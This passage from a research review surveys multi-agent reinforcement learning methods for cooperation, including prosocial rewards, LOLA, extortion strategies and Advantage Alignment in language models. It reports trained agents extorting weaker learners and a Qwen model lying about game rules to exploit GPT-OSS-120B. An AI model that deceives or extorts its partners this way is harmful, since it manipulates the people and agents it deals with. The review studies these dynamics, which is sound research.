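| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

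The all-altruist populations earned a lot but divided it very unequally. Every agent aimed to receive nothing itself, but they could not all achieve this. Most served the group, while a few specialised in eating the apples. Altruism would look like the best policy in HarvestPatch if collective return were the only measure.

The 45° populations did badly because the angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so payoffs of 1 and 1 meet a 45° target just as well as payoffs of 3 and 3. McKee and colleagues also chose the penalty weight, w, by testing all-altruist populations, so the penalty may have been too weak for the others.

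It is less clear that diversity itself caused the mixed populations' success. The best ones had an average target of 75°, which no uniform population had, so they may have done well because their agents were strongly but not completely altruistic. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets improved results only slightly in HarvestPatch, mainly when the average was high, and did not reliably improve them in Cleanup. The results do show that a group of complete altruists can be a poor design, even if nobody outside the group exploits them.

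### Rewards for influencing others

All the rewards so far require an agent to know what others receive. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by rewarding agents for changing what others do. An agent compares its partner's likely next action, given what the agent just did, with the partner's likely action averaged over everything the agent could have done. Its influence reward is the difference between these two probability distributions, summed over all the other agents:

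cₖ = Σⱼ D_KL[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ].

Here aₖ is the agent's action, aⱼ is another agent's action, sⱼ is what the other agent can see, and D_KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the agent moves half the time, and its partner goes to the river 90% of the time when the agent moves and 10% of the time when it stays still. The partner then goes to the river 50% of the time overall, and the agent's reward for moving is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the partner ignores the agent, the reward is 0.

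Agents with this reward earned more together in Cleanup and Harvest than agents trained only on their own apples. In one Cleanup run, an influential agent moved only when it was going after an apple, so the others could tell from its movements when there were apples they could not see. In another experiment, agents could send messages, and those whose actions were most influenced by messages tended to collect more apples.

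Jaques and colleagues first calculated influence by reading the other agents' policies directly. In a third experiment, each agent learned to predict the others' behavior from their visible actions, so agents could train independently. Together, these agents still earned more than the best earlier agents in the two games, even though the earlier agents could see each other's rewards.

The influence reward removes the need to see other agents' payoffs, but it has no direct link to their welfare. An agent could earn it by blocking or threatening others. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that messages are safer because a listener trained on its own reward can ignore any that don't help it. This protection depends on repeated contact, because a speaker that lies loses its influence only if the listener has time to learn not to trust it.

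### Adding an ethical objective

A designer may care more about a particular value, such as not taking advantage of others, than about anyone's total payoff. Rodriguez-Soto and co-authors developed a multi-objective method for this, which gives an agent one reward for its own goal and another for ethical conduct. The designer calculates how much weight the ethical reward needs for the agent to learn ethical conduct while pursuing its own goal.

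Suppose, for example, that an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma maximises its own payoff plus w times the ethical reward, which is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. Against a defector, cooperating is worth w and defecting is worth 1. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + w and defecting is worth 5. Cooperating is therefore better in both cases if w is above 2.

The designer also decides what counts as ethical. An agent that always receives the ethical reward for cooperating is as exploitable as one with a high prosocial weight. If the ethical reward only penalised defecting against a cooperator, a weight above 2 would still keep the agent from exploiting cooperators, but the agent could defect against a defector.

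A guarantee of this kind is about which policy is best for the agent, so it has several requirements:

- The environment must allow the ethical conduct.
- The ethical reward must score conduct correctly, including conduct the designer did not foresee.
- The designer must know how much an agent could gain by behaving unethically, because the weight has to outweigh that gain.
- Training must find the best policy, which is far from certain with neural networks in a large environment.

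With several agents, the weight needed for cooperation also depends on how the others behave. For example, a weight of 1.5 makes cooperation the best choice against a defector but not against a cooperator.

### Who sets the weights?

The main objection to prosocial rewards is that someone has to see everyone's payoffs and put them on a common scale. Hughes and colleagues let every agent observe the others' recent rewards, but note that privacy may prevent this in realistic settings.

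The scale of the payoffs matters as much as access to them. Suppose the column agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma records its payoffs in units that make every number ten times larger. The row agent now cooperates at any weight above about 0.06, while the column agent needs a weight above 0.87 to always cooperate. If both have a weight of 0.5, the row agent cooperates, the column agent defects, and the row agent gets 0. A company could produce the same result on purpose by exaggerating what its agent stands to gain.

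One reply is that agents can learn the weights, so a designer doesn't have to guess them. Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues tested a method for this in *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (2023). Each agent passes part of its reward to others and adjusts the shares during training to serve a goal for the whole group. An optional penalty keeps the new rewards close to the original ones.

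In one version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent chooses a level of cooperation x between 0 and 1. Agent 1 loses x₁² from its own effort and (1 − x₂)² when its partner doesn't fully cooperate. If both agents put weight a on the other's loss and 1 − a on their own, each chooses x = a. Two selfish agents (a = 0) lose 1 each, while two with a = 0.5 lose 0.5 each. Two completely selfless agents (a = 1) also lose 1 each, because raising x above 0.5 adds more to an agent's own loss than it takes off its partner's. Learning the weights could help agents avoid both extremes.

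In a seven-player version of Cleanup, Kwon and colleagues compared learned sharing with training every agent on the sum of all rewards. Agents trained on the summed reward collected plenty of apples, but two or three of them did all the cleaning while the rest ate. With learned sharing and a group goal that combined total reward with equality, agents collected about as many apples and divided them much more evenly, apparently because they took turns cleaning. This comparison used only three training runs.

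Adding equality to agents' goal can improve efficiency. In a simulated road network, four drivers took 65 minutes each until a new shortcut opened. All four then took the same route, and the time rose to 80 minutes. Across ten training runs, agents that learned to share with the goal of reducing both travel time and inequality had shorter trips than agents whose only goal was to reduce travel time.

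Kwon and colleagues also found that sharing rewards changes nothing if all agents already have the same reward. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that can only redistribute losses, without changing the total, cannot reach an outcome in which one cooperates more than halfway and the other less. A stronger penalty for departing from the original rewards also pulled the agents back towards mutual defection.

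Learned weights therefore resolve only part of the objection. The designer no longer has to guess how much reward agents should share, but the method still adds one agent's reward to another's, and someone still has to choose the group's goal. A company that runs a fleet of delivery robots can see all their rewards and put them on one scale, but rival companies cannot do this for each other's agents.

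## Can self-interested agents learn to cooperate through reciprocity?

A selfish partner can exploit an agent that cooperates unconditionally, as agents with a high prosocial weight do. Reciprocity removes this weakness. If an agent returns cooperation and punishes defection, a patient partner does best by cooperating, even if it cares only about its own reward.

Self-interested agents rarely learn to reciprocate on their own, because gradient updates push both agents towards defection before either has learned to retaliate. A designer can build reciprocity in by hand, or change the learning rule or the training partners so that agents learn it.

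### Building tit-for-tat by hand

Tit-for-tat is easy to play when the only moves are "cooperate" and "defect". In a longer game, an agent has to judge whether a series of steps across a board amounts to defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, handled this by training two pairs of policies in self-play. Training on the sum of both players' rewards produced cooperative policies, and training on each player's own reward produced selfish ones. The finished agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, starts with its cooperative policy and follows a switching rule:

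1. At each step, it estimates how much its partner gained by departing from cooperation, D = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_C). Here a is the partner's action, a_C is what the cooperative policy would have done in its place, and Q is the partner's expected return if both players cooperate from then on.
2. It adds D to a running total.
3. When the total passes a threshold T, it plays its selfish policy for k steps, with k long enough for the partner to lose more than α times what it gained.
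4. It then resets the total to zero and cooperates again.

The agent estimates D by simulating many copies of the game. Half begin with the partner's real action and half with the cooperative one, and D is the difference in the partner's average return between the two halves.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 0 and α just above 1, a partner that defects once gains 2 compared with mutual cooperation, and each round of mutual defection loses it 2. One round of punishment would only cancel the gain, so the agent punishes for two. A partner that always defects then gets 5, 1 and 1 in a repeating cycle, an average of 2.33, which is less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. The agent averages 0.67, a little less than the 1 it would get by always defecting, because it keeps offering to cooperate. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after each punishment to limit this loss.

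The agent was tested in the Coin Game, where a player defects by taking coins of the other player's colour. The table gives average points per game.

| Agent's strategy | Score with a copy of itself | Score with a selfish partner | Partner's score if it cooperates | Partner's score if it is selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperative | 68 | −56 | 68 | 109 |
| Always selfish | 2 | 2 | −56 | 2 |
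| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −14 | 65 | 32 |
| Permanent retaliation | 2 | 2 | −56 | 3 |

Only the tit-for-tat agent made cooperation the better choice for its partner. The agent that retaliated permanently failed because it counted any action that differed from its own cooperative policy as a defection, so it soon turned selfish even with a copy of itself. The tit-for-tat agent ignored a different action if the partner gained nothing by it. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new selfish agents against fixed partners, the new agents exploited the partner that always cooperated but learned to cooperate with the tit-for-tat agent, and both players earned more as a result.

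The evidence from a second game, a version of Atari Pong, is weaker. A player who scored a point gained 1 and the opponent lost 2. According to the summary of results, the tit-for-tat agent's partner gained 2.5 by cooperating instead of defecting, but in the full tournament table that partner gets −4 either way.

The method also requires the agent to know its partner's rewards and be able to simulate the game, and the designer to decide in advance what cooperation means. Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that all cooperative policies are compatible and divide the rewards in the same way. Stastny and colleagues found that when this assumption fails, agents of this type can punish each other because their standards of fairness differ.

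### Anticipating the partner's next learning step

Opponent shaping leaves the agent to discover reciprocity for itself. The best-known method is LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Self-interested training raises an agent's return V₁(θ₁, θ₂) as if its partner's parameters θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent instead maximises its return after the partner's next learning step:

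V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η ∂V₂/∂θ₂.

Here η is the partner's learning rate. For small steps, the agent changes its own parameters in proportion to

∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η (∂V₁/∂θ₂)ᵀ (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second measures how the agent's policy changes the direction of its partner's learning, and how much that change benefits the agent.

In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, this extra term makes cooperation less likely. If the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q, the partner's gradient is −(1 + p), so the partner learns to defect faster when the agent cooperates more. The extra term is −η(4 − p), which adds to the agent's own pull towards defection.

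Repeating the game makes the extra term positive. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability s after its partner cooperated and never after its partner defected, while the partner cooperates with probability q in every round. With no discounting and s and q both at 0.5, the ordinary gradient for s is −0.75, which alone would lead a self-interested agent to reciprocate less. The extra term is 9η, which is positive because a more reciprocal agent makes cooperation more rewarding for its partner. If η is above about 0.083, the agent learns to reciprocate more.

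Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated game with policies that depended only on the previous round. Each agent scored −1 when both cooperated and −2 when both defected. Over 50 training runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and matched tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When the LOLA agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, they averaged −1.17 and matched tit-for-tat 66% of the time.

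A selfish developer would have had reason to adopt LOLA in this game, because it scored better than ordinary learning against both kinds of partner. Against an ordinary learner, a LOLA agent got −1.28, while another ordinary learner got −1.99. Against a LOLA agent, another LOLA agent got −1.04, while an ordinary learner got −1.54. An agent that reasoned one level further, by assuming its partner was using LOLA, gained no advantage and got −1.17 against a LOLA agent. Foerster and colleagues caution that they tried only exploiters that learn by gradients, and that a wider search might find a way to take advantage of LOLA.

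LOLA requires access to the partner's parameters and learning rule. A rival company would be unlikely to share these, so Foerster and colleagues also had agents infer the parameters from observed actions. In the Coin Game, about 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had direct access to the parameters. With inferred parameters this fell to about 60%, not far above the 50% expected from agents that take every coin.

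The computation is also demanding. The formula's second derivative has an entry for every pair of parameters, one from each agent. That is 25 entries for two policies with five probabilities each, and a trillion for two networks with a million parameters each. Software can avoid writing out every entry, but it still has to differentiate through the partner's update, and estimates from sampled games are noisy.

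LOLA is also inconsistent when both agents use it, because each assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. In *COLA*, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of update rules to predict each other correctly. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting policies earned close to the highest possible total but did not play tit-for-tat, and a high total doesn't show that they could resist a selfish partner. Consistent update rules can also still push agents away from a stable solution they have already reached, as LOLA can.

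### How to extort a learning partner

An agent that can shape its partner's learning has no particular reason to aim for an equal split. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found strategies that reward a partner for cooperating while keeping most of the gain. With the usual payoffs, one of these strategies cooperates with the following probabilities:

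- 11/13 after both players cooperated;
- 1/2 after it cooperated and its partner defected;
- 7/26 after it defected and its partner cooperated;
- 0 after both defected.

Over a long game, whatever the partner does, the average payoffs satisfy

(extortioner's payoff − 1) = 3 × (partner's payoff − 1).

Each player gets 1 from mutual defection, so the extortioner always gains three times as much above that level as its partner does.

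| Partner's behaviour | How often the extortioner cooperates | Extortioner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cooperates at random half the time | 29% | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Always cooperates | 64% | 3.73 | 1.91 |

The partner does best by always cooperating, even though the extortioner defects in 4 rounds out of 11. Press and Dyson simulated partners that improved their own scores in small steps against a harsher extortioner, with a factor of 5 instead of 3. In all ten runs they show, the partner ended up cooperating fully and scored 1.59, while the extortioner scored 3.94.

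Tit-for-tat is the strategy in the same family with a factor of 1. A higher factor gives the extortioner a higher payoff but its partner less reason to cooperate. As the factor grows without limit, the extortioner's best payoff approaches 4.33 and its partner's approaches 1.

Extortion is unfair, but it isn't destructive competition in the sense of leaving everyone worse off, because the partner gets 1.91 instead of 1. The outcome is also Pareto-efficient, since the partner couldn't get more without the extortioner getting less than 3.73.

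Two extortioners with fixed strategies do badly together. If each insists on three times the other's gain, both demands can be met only if neither gains anything, so each gets 1. A partner that understands the situation can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers a better deal, but this is useless against an extortioner that never changes its strategy. Press and Dyson compare the situation to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can reject it, leaving both with nothing.

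### From mutual extortion to cooperation

Two extortioners can stop extorting each other if they keep learning. An agent facing the strategy in the table gets 1 by extorting back and 1.91 by always cooperating, so each extortioner has a selfish reason to cooperate more.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, built an account of cooperation on this idea. It distinguishes ordinary learners, which update their policies after each batch of games, from learning-aware agents, which observe many games in a row and maximise their total return while their partners learn. The account has three steps:

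1. A learning-aware agent learns to extort an ordinary learner, because it can see that rewarding cooperation now makes its partner more cooperative later.
2. When two agents that have learned to extort meet, each one's strategy rewards the other for cooperating, and further training makes both more cooperative.
3. A population that mixes both kinds of agent keeps both pressures going. Games with ordinary learners pull agents away from defection and towards extortion, and games with other learning-aware agents pull them from extortion towards cooperation.

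Meulemans and colleagues checked each step in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with exact gradients and 32 random seeds. Learning-aware agents extorted ordinary learners even when they started by always defecting. Two extortioners trained against each other became cooperative, as did the learning-aware agents in a mixed population. A population of only learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection. Because none of them updated its policy between the games the others observed, they could not discover that reciprocity changes how a partner learns.

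The account also explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent models its partner as an ordinary learner, which creates pressure to extort. But the modeled learner starts from the real partner's parameters and takes only a small step, so it still behaves much like another LOLA agent, which creates pressure to cooperate. If this is right, looking many steps ahead should remove the pressure to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues found that it did. LOLA agents that looked far ahead got low rewards when they played each other, and a policy from 20-step LOLA extorted a new ordinary learner trained against it.

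Meulemans and colleagues then designed a training algorithm, COALA-PG, that does not need the partner's parameters or second derivatives. The main difficulty was that an ordinary learner updates on a batch of many games at once, so one action in one game barely changes what the learner does next. But that small change affects every game in the next batch, so COALA-PG credits each action with later rewards from all of the parallel games, adding the small effects together. Agents trained this way alongside ordinary learners cooperated with each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while agents trained with an earlier method, M-FOS, did not.

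COALA-PG also worked in a two-player version of Cleanup in which players could freeze each other with a beam. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly and fired the beam less often than agents trained with earlier methods. These experiments used five random seeds.

### Ordinary training with varied partners

Meulemans and colleagues had to divide agents into two kinds that learn at different speeds. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) removed that division and got agents to cooperate by changing only their training partners.

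Their agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. Mutual cooperation earned each player 1, and mutual defection earned each 0. If only one defected, the defector earned 2 and the cooperator −1. Each learning agent spent half its games with another learning agent and half with a randomly generated fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The learning agents could use the whole history of the current game but were not given their partner's type.

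Weis and colleagues trained these agents using either self-interested training with A2C, a standard actor-critic method, or a new method called predictive policy improvement. In the new method, an agent learns to predict actions, observations and rewards, then uses those predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and favours actions that lead to higher returns. It repeats this cycle 30 times, with new games added to its training data each time.

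Across 10 random seeds, learning agents trained by either method came to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the set-up made both methods end in mutual defection:

- **Identified partners:** each agent received its partner's exact probabilities if the partner was a fixed strategy, or a signal that it was facing another learner.
- **No variety:** agents trained only against another learning agent, without the fixed strategies.

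In the original set-up, an agent has to infer its partner's strategy from the partner's moves and adjust during the game. This is in-context learning, in which the agent's behaviour changes with the recent history while its network's parameters stay the same. Other agents can learn over many games to extort an agent that adjusts within a game, just as they can extort an ordinary learner. The same agent therefore fills both roles that the earlier account gave to two kinds of agent. An agent that knows its partner from the start has no need to adjust, and an agent trained without varied partners never learns to.

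Weis and colleagues tested this explanation by separating the stages. An agent trained only against fixed strategies learned to identify its partner and find a good response within one game. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two such extortioners were trained against each other, they became more cooperative, both during individual games and over the course of training.

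The last stage was less reliable with A2C. Across five seeds, pairs of A2C extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. They also searched for the best-performing A2C settings in each experiment, so a developer who skipped this search might get worse results.

The two altered set-ups are good evidence for the proposed mechanism in this game, but they provide little evidence about how often it would work elsewhere. The game has two players, so retaliation affects only the player that defected. Each agent sees every move its partner makes, and each move is clearly either cooperation or defection. The payoffs are symmetric, so there is an obvious fair outcome, which many real negotiations lack. The networks were small, and the researchers chose the mix of partners.

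Weis and colleagues suggest that the result could extend to large language models, which already learn in context and train on varied material. They did not test this, and Liu and colleagues found that post-trained models cooperated less when they could see more of a game's history, which is one reason to doubt it. Researchers have tried opponent shaping more directly on language models, using methods such as Advantage Alignment, a later member of the LOLA family.

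### Using the same skill on weaker partners

In all of this work, agents cooperate with partners that can shape them in return and take advantage of those that cannot. The COALA-PG agents in the mixed population cooperated with each other and extorted ordinary learners, even though they had to infer from play which kind of partner they had. In the Cleanup game, agents trained only with ordinary learners got their partners to do more of the cleaning, but those partners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with earlier methods.

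A customer who deals with a company's agent could be in the same position as the ordinary learner. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played laboratory games against computer strategies. When the games were long enough and people knew they were playing a computer, the extortionate strategy earned more than a generous one, and people eventually cooperated with the two at similar rates. More than half of the extortionate computer players finished with a higher average payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them. The computers used fixed strategies, so people could not have gotten better terms by refusing to cooperate.

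One possible defence is to detect extortion. Press and Dyson's definition requires complete knowledge of a strategy's probabilities, which a partner rarely has. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) therefore develops a method for recognising extortion. Another defence is to refuse to give in, and *Outlearning extortioners* argues that such "unbending" strategies can lead to fairness and cooperation. This works only if the extortioner is still learning, and a company that has found a profitable policy could stop training it.

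## Do these objectives work on language models?

Small language models trained on these objectives behave much like the small networks in earlier experiments. In two-player games, models trained on their own rewards become greedy, and models trained on the sum of both players' rewards cooperate but are easy to exploit. A form of opponent shaping called Advantage Alignment comes closest to combining cooperation with self-protection, although some of its training runs fail. Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

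The outcome was not obvious in advance, because the networks in earlier work started out acting more or less at random, while a language model has already learned from human text and often begins a game by cooperating. Liu and colleagues found that general post-training can weaken this cooperation, but they did not train any model on the games.

### Three games for pairs of models

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of training objectives. They built three games of ten rounds each.

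The simplest game was the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. The prompt left out the game's name and labeled the two actions A and B, so that a model could not just repeat what it had learned about the dilemma in training.

In Split No-Comm, two agents divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each agent values each kind of item at either 1 or 10 apiece, and both agents see all the values. They then simultaneously claim an amount of each kind. If the claims for a kind add up to more than ten, the agents split it in proportion to their claims. Cooperating means leaving items to whoever values them more, but an agent can always protect itself by claiming ten of everything.

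Trust-and-Split adds private information and conversation. Two agents divide ten coins, and each secretly receives a hand of rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each coin at 1. Each agent sends one message in its own words, which may be a lie, and then both claim a number of coins. The game reveals the hands and claims before the next round, so an agent can find out that its partner lied and respond.

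If both agents tell the truth and the one with the winning hand takes all the coins, that agent gets 100 points and the other gets nothing. Each agent can expect to have the winning hand half the time, so each averages 50 points per round. If both claim all the coins, each gets five, worth 50 points to one agent and 5 to the other, for an average of 27.5.

### Selfish, summed and shaped rewards

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. When each model learned only from its own reward, all three families became greedy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they all started out earning more than greedy players would, but lost this advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but then claimed every coin.

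The next table compares three objectives in Trust-and-Split, with eight training runs of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct for each objective. Each cell gives average points per round, first for the agent in that row and then for its partner.

| Agent's training objective | With its own kind | With a partner trained on its own reward | With a partner trained on summed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 27.5, 27.5 | 27.5, 27.5 | 50.6, 17.5 |
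| Sum of both rewards | 49.9, 49.9 | 17.5, 50.6 | 49.9, 49.9 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6, 41.6 | 26.2, 30.0 | 44.9, 37.1 |

Agents trained on the summed reward got almost all the available points when they played each other, but only about a third as many with a selfish partner. An agent that claimed all ten coins with the winning hand would have averaged at least 25 points, even if it claimed none with the losing hand. These agents got 17.5, so they must have claimed too few coins with the winning hand, when the coins were worth most to them.

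With selfish partners, Advantage Alignment agents scored only 1.3 points less than the 27.5 they would have got by playing greedily. Selfish partners scored 30.0 with them, while other Advantage Alignment agents scored 41.6, so a selfish partner had a reason to stop playing selfishly.

Two of the eight training runs behind these averages ended in greedy play, so the other six averaged about 46 in self-play. The failed runs may also explain why Advantage Alignment agents seem to exploit partners trained on summed rewards. If the two failed runs treated those partners as selfish agents do, the other six averaged about 43 points for the agent and 44 for its partner, so they did not exploit their partners.

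In Split No-Comm, however, the failed runs explain only part of the gap. Advantage Alignment agents averaged 134.0 points with a partner programmed always to cooperate, and the partner averaged 102.7. Removing two greedy runs in the same way changes the averages to about 131 and 114, so the successful agents probably took some advantage of a partner that never retaliated. Advantage Alignment still aims at the agent's own return, which gives the agent little reason to hold back with such a partner.

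Telling a model how to behave did not replace training. Piche and colleagues instructed an untrained model to play tit-for-tat and explained what that meant in each game. The model played tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

### How Advantage Alignment works

The method changes one number in ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage, A, is how much better the agent did after taking it than the agent would have expected to do on average. Ordinary training makes an action more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. For agent 1 at step t, Advantage Alignment replaces the advantage A¹ₜ with

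A¹ₜ + βγ · A²ₜ · Σₖ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ, where the sum runs over all earlier steps k < t.

The new term multiplies the partner's advantage at this step, A²ₜ, by a weighted sum of agent 1's own advantages from earlier steps. A²ₜ is positive when things turned out better than expected for the partner, and the sum shows whether the interaction has gone well for agent 1 so far. The discount factor γ sets how quickly older steps lose weight in the sum, and β sets the weight of the new term.

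The sign of the product decides whether training pushes the agent to help or hurt its partner:

| How earlier steps went for the agent | An action that helps the partner becomes | An action that hurts the partner becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well | more likely | less likely |
| Badly | less likely | more likely |

Suppose β is 0.5, γ is 0.9, and the agent's advantages were +2 two rounds ago and +1 last round. Their discounted sum is 0.81 × 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.52. The agent now cooperates, which lowers its own advantage to −1 and raises its partner's to +2. Ordinary training would discourage this action, but with the extra part, the total is −1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 2 × 2.52, or about 1.27, so the agent learns to cooperate more in this situation. If the earlier advantages had been −2 and −1, the total would be about −3.27, and the agent would learn to cooperate much less.

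*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) derives this rule from two assumptions about the partner: it learns to maximise its own return, and it chooses an action more often the more it expects to gain from it. The agent benefits when its partner repeats actions that have been good for the agent. It cannot edit the partner's policy, but its own later actions affect how much the partner gains from those choices. If the agent is generous after good rounds and harsh after bad ones, helpful behaviour becomes more valuable to the partner, and a partner that learns will do more of it.

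LOLA does something similar to Advantage Alignment by simulating the partner's next learning step. Duque and colleagues prove that, under a technical condition on the policies, LOLA's extra term is also built from products of the two agents' advantages. Unlike LOLA, Advantage Alignment needs no second derivatives, which makes it practical for a language model with billions of parameters. In Piche and colleagues' experiments on Trust-and-Split, each run took about 48 hours on a single H100 chip, the same as self-interested training.

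The extra term also disappears at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not push agents away from a good one. But mutual defection is an equilibrium too, so the term does not help two agents that have settled into always defecting.

The multiplication creates another problem. Two negative numbers have a positive product, so an agent can increase the extra term by doing badly itself. Piche and colleagues saw this when β was too large, and when it was too small the agents went back to playing greedily. They settled on values of 0.5, 1 and 2 for the three games, so a developer would probably have to search for the right value for each new task.

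### Adapting the method to long conversations

To calculate an advantage, the trainer needs an estimate of how well the agent would normally have done. A common method for language models is to generate several answers to the same prompt and compare each answer's reward with the average. This takes too much computation in a game with many turns, because every turn has a different prompt that contains the whole conversation so far.

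Piche and colleagues instead have the agents play several complete games with the same random events, such as the hands dealt. An agent's advantage at a given turn is its return from then on, minus the average return from the same turn in the other games. If the agent collects 300 points from round 3 onwards in one game and 240, 200 and 220 in the others, its advantage is 300 − 220 = 80. Luck in the deal cannot explain the difference, since the hands were the same in every game.

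The other addition is a buffer of past agents. In half of its training games, the agent plays an earlier version of itself rather than the current one. This keeps its partners varied. Agents trained only against their latest version can forget how to deal with older strategies. Saving many versions takes little storage because training changes only a small set of added weights.

To find out which parts mattered, Piche and colleagues removed them one at a time and trained each version three times. The table gives average points per round in self-play. The last two rows show what two agents would score under each game's rules if both always played greedily or both always cooperated fully.

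| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| Without past agents | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| Without the group comparison | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| Without the Advantage Alignment term | 1.00 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| Greedy play | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Full cooperation | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |

Without the Advantage Alignment term, every run in every game became greedy, even though the agents still trained against past versions of themselves. In Trust-and-Split, where returns depend on hidden hands and on the wording of messages, the model barely learned anything without the group comparison.

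The buffer made a clear difference only in Split No-Comm, where all three runs without it became greedy. It probably did help there, although three runs is a small sample for a method that sometimes fails even with the buffer. If the buffer had no effect and a quarter of runs failed either way, all three runs would fail only about once in 64 attempts.

### Training an agent to exploit the result

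Piche and colleagues tested exploitability directly by freezing one agent and training a new one against it in Trust-and-Split, rewarding the new agent only for its own points.

They began with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model many times larger than the Qwen model they trained. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap kept growing. One of its tricks was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors and GPT-OSS-120B held rock, it said that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore claim fewer coins, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed. A single run against GPT-5 nano, a small commercial OpenAI model, gave a similar result after about 150 steps.

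When the frozen partner was an Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate instead. It could not earn more by being greedy, because the frozen agent responded to greedy claims with greedy claims and cooperated again when its partner did. This result held on average over eight runs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger models because they had no training on this game and Piche and colleagues set both to use little reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B's limited reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility that its partner was lying. More reasoning might have exposed such a simple lie. The test is evidence that an untrained model can be an easy target, but weaker evidence that a large model would still be one after suitable training.

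It also doesn't rule out better attackers. The new agents learned by one method for a limited time, and no proof limits how much agents trained by another method might gain.

### Failures and missing tests

The successful results with Advantage Alignment all come from the Qwen-2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues used the same settings to train Olmo3 7B Instruct, a model of similar size from another family, all three runs broke down. After about 400 steps, the model's choices became increasingly random and its answers no longer followed the required format. Nobody had adjusted the settings for Olmo, and doing so might have fixed this. The failed Qwen runs also had trouble with the answer format, so the failures may come partly from the instability of language model training rather than from the idea behind the objective.

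Training also requires the partner's advantages, which are calculated from its rewards. A company can supply these rewards when it trains its agent against copies of itself, and the agent does not need them after training. This improves on methods that require rival developers to share information. But the company still has to guess what its agent's real partners will want, and an agent trained on a wrong guess could mistake fair behaviour for greed.

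All three games have two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups, which adds one product for each of the other agents. The agent's own past advantages enter every product in the same way. So if one member has been greedy, the formula pushes the agent to be harsher towards the whole group, including those who cooperated.

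### Training on moral rewards

A designer who does not want to depend on retaliation can reward a model for acting morally. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion parameters, in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They turned two traditions in moral philosophy into rewards:

- **Utilitarian:** the agent's reward is the sum of both players' payoffs.
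- **Deontological:** the agent pays a penalty if it defects against a partner that cooperated on the previous move. No other action affects its reward.

The usual payoffs always add up to more when the agent cooperates, so the utilitarian agent has the same weakness as the agents trained on summed rewards in Trust-and-Split. The deontological rule forbids only exploitation, so the agent has no reason to defect against a defector unless the designer also rewards it for its own payoff.

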